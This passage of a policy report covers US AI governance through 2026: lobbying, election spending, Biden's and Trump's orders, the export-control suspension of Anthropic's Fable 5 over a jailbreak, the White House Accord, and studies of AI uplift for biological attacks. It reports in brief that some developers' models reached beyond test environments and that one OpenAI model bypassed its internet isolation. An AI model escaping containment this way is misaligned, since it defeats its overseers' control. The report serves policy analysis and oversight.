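Five of the six subjects appear in section 4, but only the reporting of clusters became a requirement in roughly the form Alstott wanted, and the thresholds still differed. Alstott suggested covering clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips. A leading chip of 2023 performed very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 10,000 would perform about 10¹⁹, a tenth of the capacity at which the order required reporting. Alstott's strongest proposal, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's reviews of rocket launches, was reduced to a duty to report test results. Cruz's claim is wrong about the safe harbour, at least as far as section 4 goes, and too strong about most of the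 rest.

Of the remaining matches, the shared figure of 10²⁶ is the most striking, because a precise number is less likely than a general idea to recur by chance. But anyone who wanted a round number just above the largest existing models might have chosen it. Alstott also testified only 41 days before Biden signed the order, when officials had probably settled much of the text, so the testimony could just as easily have reflected a draft as shaped one.

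Others in the same circle shared Alstott's ideas. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-136* (2023), the other two witnesses that day were Gregory Allen, co-author of the 2017 study for Matheny, and Dewey Murdick, who ran the centre Matheny had founded. Because all three gave similar advice, a match between White House policy and any one witness's advice doesn't show who persuaded the White House.

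According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, some tasks in the order Trump signed in June 2026 resemble tasks in Biden's order, which Trump had revoked. Officials in an administration hostile to Biden's order can evidently arrive at similar measures, whether by copying or because the problem suggests them. Textual resemblance is therefore consistent with RAND's influence on Biden's order but adds little to the direct evidence, Politico's report of written drafts and Matheny's own remark. Neither can establish whether Biden's order would have been much different without RAND.

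Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Pentagon who later ran a company that tests AI for government, also disputes the idea that a private network had to alert the security agencies to AI. He told VentureBeat that officials had worked on AI safety long before effective altruists "stumbled into Washington policymaking circles". JASON's January 2017 warning about unreliable neural networks supports his account.

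### Newer groups and their opponents

Organisations that campaign openly for laws joined the research centres in 2023. Matsakis traced their funding. The Center for AI Safety, funded partly by Open Philanthropy, registered its first federal lobbyist that year. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy was supported by Rethink Priorities, a think tank that had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy for AI governance work. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, whose founder talked explicitly about superintelligence, relied on anonymous donors in technology and finance and had already met two dozen lawmakers. Americans for Responsible Innovation started with money from one of its founders, the entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend. Both Gastfriend and the Policy Institute's founder had been active in effective altruism, so shared beliefs connected some groups that did not share a funder.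 The defence think tank CNAS had also received money from Open Philanthropy.

The opposition was larger and richer. Politico reported that by 2024 IBM and Meta were leading a loosely coordinated campaign that also included the chipmaker Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, smaller AI companies and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. They presented AI as a business opportunity and argued that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China.

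Some lawmakers changed their tone. Representative Ted Lieu, who had said in 2023 that he was "freaked out" by advanced AI, now wanted to know exactly what harm a law would prevent. Representative Jay Obernolte, who chaired a House group on AI and had talked with IBM and its allies for months, called licensing "the wrong path". Lobbying may have influenced them, but so may the lack of evidence that Lieu complained about.

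The number of lobbyists working on AI rose by 120 per cent in 2023, and industry hired 85 per cent of them, according to figures cited by Wei, Ezell and colleagues in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*. They interviewed 17 sets of AI policy experts, including congressional staff, academics and think-tank leaders, about "regulatory capture", which they define as industry influence on a policy that harms the public interest.

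In 15 of the 17 interviews, the experts said that industry sets the agenda. They mentioned direct advocacy in 13 and influence over academics in 10. Most interviewees did not think industry had yet captured American AI policy. When they worried about capture, they mostly feared weak rules or none, whereas Cruz and Raji feared strict rules that protect big companies. These are informed opinions rather than measurements, and the lead author held a fellowship at RAND, one of the institutions in dispute. Still, the interviews suggest that industry's lobby was larger than the one Open Philanthropy's critics were looking at.

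Under Trump the opponents gained more direct access. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, helped persuade Trump not to sign an order on AI in May 2026. An outline had asked companies to give the government access to new models 90 days before release. Defense One (2026) reported that the version Trump signed in June, after industry complaints, asked for 30 days. A change between drafts is much better evidence of influence than a resemblance between testimony and an order, because it shows what the text looked like before the lobbying.

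Sacks also co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. Its first group of appointees under Trump contained one scientist, according to the Revolving Door Project's *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026).

### Election money in 2025 and 2026

From August 2025 the two camps fought through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. One of these, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors (Stan, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). By April 2026 Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network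 takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026).

Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic announced $20 million for a related nonprofit, Public First Action (WYSU, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the group from spending the money on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave Public First $1 million.

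Both camps accept some safeguards and disagree mainly over whether a federal standard should replace state laws, according to an article that Rep. Ted Lieu's office posted.

Published totals differ because some cover donations and others cover campaign spending. AI companies and their leaders had given over $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits by late September, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Stan cited a tally of $79 million spent on races for 68 seats in Congress by early November. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million in the bank.

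Groups spent more than a quarter of that $79 million for or against one candidate. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, ran in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future helped defeat Bores without electing an opponent of regulation.

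After that race the committees grew cautious. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, which campaign-finance observers attributed to public anger about data centres and jobs. Two of Leading the Future's affiliates then spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Most Republicans either camp backed in the closest races also lost. Fortune (2026) had noted in June, after 35 elections, that the companies were getting very little in return for their spending, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

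### A community of experts

Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a network of specialists who share values and ways of producing knowledge, and who advise governments on that basis. The people who worry about catastrophic AI risk fit this description fairly well. They recruit through online forums and career advice, and they have produced a body of forecasts and technical research.

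Frazier (2024) noted in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* that the community's membership is loose and based on shared concerns. It includes computer scientists, lawyers and even people who build the systems they fear. Frazier thought this variety made the community hard to dismiss as a fringe or as a front for one interest. But in May 2024 he found little sign that it had slowed AI development. Companies had continued their work despite a widely publicized letter calling for a pause.

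Kalish (2025), in *Existential Risk*, compared the United States and China between 2015 and 2024 and blamed great-power rivalry for the failure of a well-organised community of experts to win lasting influence in either country. In Washington, early interest under Biden gave way to deregulation and to treating AI as a strategic asset. In Beijing, the state adopted the language of AI ethics but put ideological conformity and national security first. Kalish concluded that governments sideline even strong expert communities when the experts' advice conflicts with the pursuit of power.

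The comparison is useful because the two political systems have so little else in common. But it cannot separate the effect of rivalry from that of other events in Washington, above all a change of president and a well-funded industry campaign. These causes reinforced one another, since fear of China was the industry's best argument against regulation. Chip controls also fit Kalish's account, but there rivalry helped the policy. Security hawks and effective altruists both supported the controls, which were the major policy that people from the network came closest to shaping.

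Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, as one would expect from Kalish's argument. The renewed interest in testing models before release is harder to explain that way, because rivalry with China had not eased by June 2026. But Mythos Preview had appeared by then, which suggests officials responded more to its hacking ability than to the think tanks, although the think tanks had spent years preparing the kind of proposals officials then needed.

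## What do US orders and laws say about catastrophic AI risk?

US orders and laws on advanced AI deal mainly with misuse, especially hacking and biological weapons. President Biden's 2023 executive order also covered systems that evade human control. Trump's officials gave that danger much less attention until September 2026, when the White House acknowledged a version of it after AI systems had broken out of their developers' tests. Both presidents relied on voluntary agreements and on statutes Congress had written for other purposes.

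### Biden's order of October 2023

Executive Order 14110, to which RAND staff had contributed, introduced the category "dual-use foundation model". "Dual-use" describes technology with both civilian and military applications. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines such a model as one that learns from broad data, works across a wide range of contexts, and has at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The model must also perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it does, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety.

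Biden's order gives three examples of such tasks:

- making it much easier for non-experts to design, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses in a wide range of targets;
- permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or concealment.

Weapons and cyberattacks are forms of misuse. Evasion of oversight is closer to the loss-of-control argument, although the wording doesn't specify whether a person uses a model to hide from inspectors or the model itself does the evading. The drafters seem to have had the model in mind too, because the reporting rules required companies to report any tests of whether a model could copy itself and spread.

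A model with the dangerous abilities met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to keep users away from them. This makes sense if users can get round the safeguards or thieves can steal the model. In June 2026 the government and Anthropic fell out over how much such safeguards should count.

The order used computing power as a stand-in for danger because officials cannot test a model before it exists. Until the Commerce Department set other conditions, companies had to report on any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. Owners also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second. At full capacity, such a cluster would reach the general threshold in about 12 days (10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds) and the biological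 one in about 17 minutes.

These thresholds are easy to check, but they measure the computing power used to train a model, not the danger it poses. If engineers learn to train an equally capable model with a tenth of that computing power, the new model can fall below the threshold and still help someone make a weapon.

Biden based the reporting duties on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. The stated purpose was to ensure the continuous availability of safe, reliable and effective AI. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, objected that earlier presidents had used the Act for tangible crises of supply and production, and that Biden had no authority to use it to regulate AI. The objection is serious, because asking whether a model might deceive people is very different from making sure that factories can deliver.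 The best reply is that the Act also lets officials collect information from industry, and that Biden required developers to provide information, not to get permission to proceed. He used a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, for the planned rules on foreign customers of American cloud companies.

Biden also wrote that the speed of progress in AI "compels the United States to lead", but the order does not treat defeat by a rival as a catastrophe in itself. The order leaves military use to a separate memorandum.

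### The memorandum of October 2024

That memorandum, NSM-25, came a year later and is the only one of these texts that addresses all four arguments. In it, Biden made the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute the government's main contact for AI developers and told it to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The testers were to check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. They were also to check whether it could carry out malicious actions on its own, or automate the development of other models that could.

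Biden assigned the more sensitive testing to two other agencies, with the NSA to run classified tests of hacking ability and the Department of Energy to examine nuclear and radiological dangers. Other passages addressed rivalry with other countries by pressing the security agencies to adopt AI faster and directing intelligence officers to watch for foreign attempts to steal American AI technology. A companion framework limited how the agencies themselves could use AI, including in decisions about nuclear weapons.

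In an order from his last week in office (Federal Register, 2025), Biden cited both the 2023 order and the memorandum as support for a fair, open and competitive AI market. His administration evidently saw no conflict between testing for catastrophic dangers and promoting the industry.

### Repeal, and a new name for the testers

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, ending its reporting duties. He left the memorandum in place that day but ordered a review of all Biden's national security memoranda. Three days later he made American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy and gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan for it.

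In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped "safety" from the name of the AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. Lutnick also gave it new tasks that reflected the rivalry with China, such as comparing American systems with foreign ones and looking for hidden back doors in adversaries' models. It was also to resist burdensome regulation of American technology by foreign governments.

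Lutnick did not include loss of control in his list of dangers. He told the centre to concentrate on risks its staff could demonstrate, and in mid-2025 most of the case for loss of control rested on theory and laboratory experiments. The restriction was a reasonable way to set priorities for a small office, but it left the government's main civilian testers without an explicit instruction to look for loss of control before it appeared outside the laboratory.

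### The AI Action Plan of July 2025

The plan Trump had asked for is titled *Winning the Race*. Its central theme, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*, is that winning the AI race is a national security and economic imperative. Trump wrote in it that breakthroughs could "reshape the global balance of power". The plan's passages on risk are mostly instructions to federal agencies. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws and policies, classifies the plan as applying mainly to the government rather than the private sector.

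The plan acknowledged that the most powerful AI systems might soon create new dangers in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It put CAISI in charge of testing for these dangers together with developers. It also proposed a centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security, where operators of power grids and other critical systems could share warnings about AI-related threats.

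Trump's advisers went further than Biden on biology. Both administrations wanted federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. Trump's advisers also wanted a way to enforce this instead of relying on suppliers' assurances, and they wanted suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. Screening works whether or not an attacker has used AI, so even someone who doubts that AI helps attackers much has reason to support it.

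The plan treats control of AI as a research problem. It acknowledges that developers do not understand the inner workings of frontier models well, which makes the models hard to trust in defence, and it proposes that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, fund work on understanding and controlling them. JASON gave the Pentagon much the same warning about neural networks in 2017. The plan therefore supports some of the research wanted by people who worry about loss of control, but it does so because an army cannot rely on a weapon that behaves unpredictably.

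### General AI enters defence law

Congress went further in the NDAA for fiscal year 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025. It ordered the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, under the deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must study AI systems more advanced than any in use, including artificial general intelligence. It must examine where the technology is heading and what rivals are doing, and propose how the Pentagon should adopt such systems and limit their risks. Its report is due by the end of January 2027.

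The same law created a team to assess the AI models the Pentagon uses and called for security requirements for the companies that supply them. Lawmakers left Senator Banks's GAIN AI Act on chip sales out of it.

JASON had advised the Pentagon to keep its spending on general AI modest, so a legal duty to plan for general AI is a change. But the duty falls on the Pentagon, and the steering committee cannot inspect a company's unreleased model. Lawmakers also did not ask the committee to consider how terrorists or criminals might use such a model.

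### The order on early access

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The full text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), refers to "new national security considerations" but does not contain the words "catastrophic" or "safety". The order requires officials to measure only one capability, hacking. It omits biological weapons and the evasion of human control, which were both prominent in Biden's order.

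Much of the order concerns cyber defence. Agencies had 30 days to start strengthening their own networks and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain better tools. The Treasury was to lead a clearinghouse in which government and industry would find software flaws, decide which were most urgent and distribute fixes. In the security analysts' formula, these measures reduce vulnerability, while a separate instruction to prosecute people who hack with AI is meant to reduce the threat.

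Early access works in stages. The NSA and other agencies develop classified tests of hacking ability and set a threshold, and the NSA's director decides whether a model crosses it and becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask for a ruling while still developing the model. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company receives it. The developer and officials then choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, which get the model after the government but before the public so that they can repair their systems.

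Every stage is voluntary. Trump added that nothing in these provisions authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

The Congressional Research Service said the scheme could leave gaps if big developers declined to take part, the threshold covered too few models, or 30 days proved too short. It also warned that a government store of sensitive details about models would attract attackers. In *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the Brennan Center doubted that the agencies could do the work, for which the order provided no new money. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of three agencies that share responsibility for the tests, had lost a third of its staff and had no Senate-confirmed leader. The Treasury had expertise in banking but lacked wider expertise in AI.

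Three days later Trump signed a companion document, National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, to speed up the security agencies' use of AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum requires the systems they adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". So in June 2026 the White House formally required that people be able to control the AI the government used, but it did not apply that requirement to what companies built.

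### How two models disappeared

On 12 June, ten days after Trump disclaimed any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic offering its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department's letter ordered Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and the company's own employees. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

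The law firm Greenberg Traurig explained in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had some of these removed and was available to a limited group. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, a "deemed export", so it can apply to users inside the country. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone rather than try to sort its customers by nationality. Greenberg Traurig called the case the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

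The government's letter did not explain its concern in detail. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way round the model's safeguards. By the company's account, the method amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. Anthropic said this had turned up only a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It added that US and British officials had helped to test the safeguards before launch, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities.

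Anthropic argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so a rule that one narrow jailbreak justifies a recall would block the release of nearly all new models. The argument is sound if the jailbreak was as trivial as the company described. But Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake, and the government published nothing that would let outsiders check the company's description. The 2023 definition counted a model with dangerous abilities as dangerous however strong its safeguards were.

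The Commerce Department lifted its export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 on 30 June, after 18 days. By then, Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The model was back the next day, under what Bove (2026) called a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

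### A licence by another name?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare (Conner, 2026). In the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that no single step amounts to licensing but that several together do.

On 26 June, after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. The company said it had done so at the government's request and had told officials who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly. In early August officials reportedly finished the "voluntary framework" that the June order had called for, but would not publish it. Conner saw the action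 against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer, which made the framework voluntary in name only.

Agreement with Conner on this point crosses party lines. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, reached the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

Just Security, a legal journal, argued that the government could not lawfully impose licensing under the June order, because Trump invoked no statute permitting it and courts would immediately block an attempt. This is a good argument about formal licensing, but it doesn't rebut Conner's view, since Conner also thinks the system lacks a basis in law. A court can strike down a rule only after somebody challenges it, and a company that fears losing its main product overnight may prefer to comply. The Brennan Center similarly argued that developers can in theory release a model over the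 government's objections, but know that they could face legal and financial retaliation.

The evidence for a settled system is still thin, with one case of compulsion and one request that OpenAI accepted and might have accepted without the example of Anthropic. "Licensing" may also be too generous a word, since a licensing law would normally have published standards, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal. Conner's open questions include which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) announced a lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy to obtain the framework's text.

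Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Conner suggested that an administration could secretly approve its own party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and refuse the other party's. No one has shown that this happened, but nothing made public so far would prevent it.

Most of these critics do not object to the government having this power. Conner wants Congress to let presidents temporarily restrict a dangerous model, subject to disclosure and judicial review. Anthropic also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. Biden's order, which Trump had denounced as a burden on innovation, did not give any official that power.

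### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of protection:

- **Internal controls.** Companies monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
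- **An internal checking team.** Its members make sure that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** This independent body also assesses whether the controls work.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from everyone involved and see that the company acts on them.

The language on unintended hacking meant that a White House text again addressed loss of control. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which their models reached beyond test environments, which can happen without a malicious user. The signatories accepted that a developer has to monitor a model during training, long before the NSA would become involved under the early-access order.

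Deutscher (2026) noted in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six companies already had several of the measures in place. These had not always worked, and one OpenAI model had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the internet. Failures like this are a good reason to have outsiders test the controls, since OpenAI presumably believed its own were adequate.

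The accord's structure resembles the one that governs the accounts of large American companies, with internal controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Congress put that structure into law after the Enron scandal, with penalties for executives who certify false accounts and a public body to oversee the auditors. The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and its text leaves open the possibility of later laws, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

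Mascellino reported that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Until they set a standard, the auditors may have no common one to apply. Deutscher mentioned an earlier industry effort, a framework for AI safety audits that the startup AIUC released in 2025 with input from several prominent AI companies. Each company appoints its own auditor, which is normal in financial auditing but makes the lack of penalties matter more.

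### Which arguments each text adopts

| Text | Misuse | Defeat by a rival | Loss of control | Military accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Weapons and hacking | Background aim | Evasion of oversight | Left to the memorandum |
| National security memorandum (2024) | Weapons and hacking | Yes | Tests of autonomous behaviour | Limits on agencies' own use |
| CAISI's mandate (2025) | Weapons and hacking | Study of rivals' models | Dropped | Dropped |
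| AI Action Plan (2025) | Weapons and hacking | Main theme | Research only | Unreliable models in defence |
| NDAA for 2026 | Mostly absent | Study of rivals' progress | Planning for general AI | Assessment of the Pentagon's models |
| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | Hacking only | Background aim | Dropped | Dropped |
| Export-control directive (June 2026) | Apparently hacking | Unclear | Absent | Absent |
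| White House Accord (September 2026) | Weapons and hacking | Absent | Unintended hacking by models | Absent |

Presidents have imposed requirements on AI developers mainly to address misuse, through Biden's reporting rules and the letter to Anthropic. Biden's rules also covered loss of control, but since their repeal only the companies' own promises have addressed that danger. The provisions on military accidents bind only the government, which can waive or rewrite most of them without asking Congress.

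## How good is the evidence that AI helps attackers cause mass harm?

The evidence that AI helps attackers is strong for hacking and much weaker for biological weapons. By December 2026, an AI model could break into a well-secured simulated company network without human help, and attackers were using AI in a growing number of real intrusions. In biology, AI greatly improves novices' answers to written questions, but in the largest laboratory trial it did not clearly improve their ability to do the lab work. No public study in either field has covered every step from a malicious idea to mass harm.

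### The argument from expertise

Few people want to kill on a large scale, and few of those who do know how. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, yet its attempts at biological weapons failed, and its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed about a dozen people. Large cyberattacks have also required scarce skills, and often a team of specialists working for months. If AI supplies the missing expertise, the number of capable attackers can grow even if no more people want to attack.

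AI could help attackers cause mass harm with biology in two ways, according to experts whose discussion the Federation of American Scientists (2026) summarised. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, could spread know-how to many more people, and specialised design tools could let already skilled people do more damage. The two dangers may merge as chatbots learn to run the design tools. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested seven AI agents and found that they could carry out the first steps of using such tools, which might make the tools accessible to less expert users.

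The argument that AI helps attackers cause mass harm holds only if lack of knowledge is what stops would-be attackers, and if AI gives them more of that knowledge than a search engine does. A person with perfect instructions may still fail because they lack materials, equipment, patience or practical skill. Most published studies compare people who have AI with people who have only the internet, so they test the second condition much better than the first.

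### Planning exercises

In the best-known early test, RAND had 15 teams of three people play attackers and plan a biological attack in one of four scenarios (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, 2024). Every team could use the internet, and in each scenario two teams also had a chatbot, each a different one. RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk of such an attack".

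The result is now mainly of historical interest, since the chatbots dated from 2023. It was also weak when it appeared, because there was one team for each chatbot in each scenario, so only a very large effect could have stood out from the ordinary differences between teams. Walsh (2024) thought the conclusion that language models do not increase the risk might be overstated, because the study tested only the ability to produce a plan.

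AI developers also ran trials. In early 2024, OpenAI recruited 100 people, half of them with doctorates in biology. It gave half of the participants GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half the internet alone. Those with GPT-4 gave slightly more accurate and complete answers, but OpenAI called the difference too small to be conclusive. Anthropic reported a much larger effect in May 2025. People who drafted plans with Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as people with the internet alone, and the company released the model under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out a serious danger.

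Developers choose the task, the scoring and what to publish, so their trials warrant some caution. They have incentives to report both high and low uplift, because a finding of high uplift obliges a company to spend money on safeguards but also advertises how powerful its product is.

### What the models know

In 2025 virologists and AI researchers published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists correctly answered about 22 per cent of the questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model answered about 44 per cent correctly. The result alarmed many people because it concerned troubleshooting, which a novice would once have needed an experienced colleague to help with.

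Scores on the test are weak evidence of whether anyone can carry out an attack. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a newer model, describes the test as measuring "risk-relevant virology knowledge", not the ability to misuse biology from start to finish. The questions also exclude explicitly hazardous material.

A model's knowledge matters only if a novice can extract it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested this by giving novices written questions and coding problems, with or without AI. On the virology test, novices with AI scored 27.7 per cent and those with only the internet scored 5.1 per cent. On a similar test about human pathogens, the scores were 41.3 and 10.4 per cent.

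Across all the tasks, the study describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is an odds ratio, so reading it as a ratio of success rates slightly exaggerates the difference. Accuracy was about 5 per cent without AI and just over 17 per cent with it, or roughly three and a half times as high. The effect is still large and very unlikely to be due to chance. The one exception was a set of long-form virology tasks, on which novices with AI did no better than those without it.

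Brent and McKelvey (2025) gave a very different assessment of the danger in a RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They argued that earlier evaluations had put too much weight on tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn through practice and find hard to write down. In their view, much of what a weapon-maker needs can be put into words, and existing models could already guide a motivated user. They called for tests focused on the steps that success depends on.

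Their objection to the earlier tests is a good one, since an evaluation that assumes novices will fail at laboratory work may miss a real danger. But their own evidence consisted of past cases and written guidance from chatbots, which they judged accurate. Nobody in the study followed the guidance in a laboratory. RAND's two reports therefore contradict each other less sharply than their conclusions suggest, because the first compared the plans that teams wrote and the second examined what models could explain.

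### What novices could do in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this question in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five basic tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instruction in how to do the tasks. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

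The main measure was completion of the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI managed it, as did five of the 76 without. Uplift is the ratio of the two success rates:

Uplift = (4 ÷ 77) ÷ (5 ÷ 76) = 5.2% ÷ 6.6% = 0.79

There were only nine successes in total, so a little luck could have changed the result. Taken alone, the figure suggests that AI made people about a fifth less likely to succeed, but the ratio would have been 1.18 if two more people in the AI group had finished.

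A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. Statisticians usually work it out on the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error here is:

√(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) ≈ 0.65

Calculated on a logarithmic scale, the 95 per cent interval extends from 0.79 by a factor of about 3.6 in each direction, giving a range of 0.22 to 2.8. Hong and colleagues used a method better suited to small numbers and obtained a range of 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters or more than doubling it.

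The finding of "no significant difference" is therefore a poor reason for reassurance. The researchers planned the trial assuming that about 19 per cent of people would succeed without AI and 40 per cent with it. They later calculated that, with so few people succeeding, a trial of this size would detect a real doubling of the odds of success only about 36 per cent of the time.

Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. Among people with AI, 69 per cent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of those without it, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after seeing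 how few people had finished, so its result is suggestive rather than confirmed.

The models did not make up for the participants' inexperience. They often gave wrong answers on the most technical task, and novices could not easily spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because videos show a competent person doing the work.

AI can triple novices' scores on paper yet barely change what they finish in the laboratory, because laboratory work demands more than written tasks do. A written test measures whether someone can correctly answer a question that an expert has already framed. In a planning exercise, people must also find the right questions, but they handle nothing that can spill, die or become contaminated. Laboratory work adds the need for manual skill and for noticing one's own mistakes. Even the laboratory trial left out much of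 what an attacker would have to do. The organisers supplied the room, equipment and materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project.

The trial also quickly became outdated. It used models released in or before August 2025, and by December 2026 developers had released several stronger generations. Its figures don't reflect any improvement since the trial in AI or in novices' ability to use it.

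### How well AI can hack

Evaluators can test hacking far more directly. They can build a network, let a model attack it and watch what happens without endangering anyone, and they can repeat the test cheaply.

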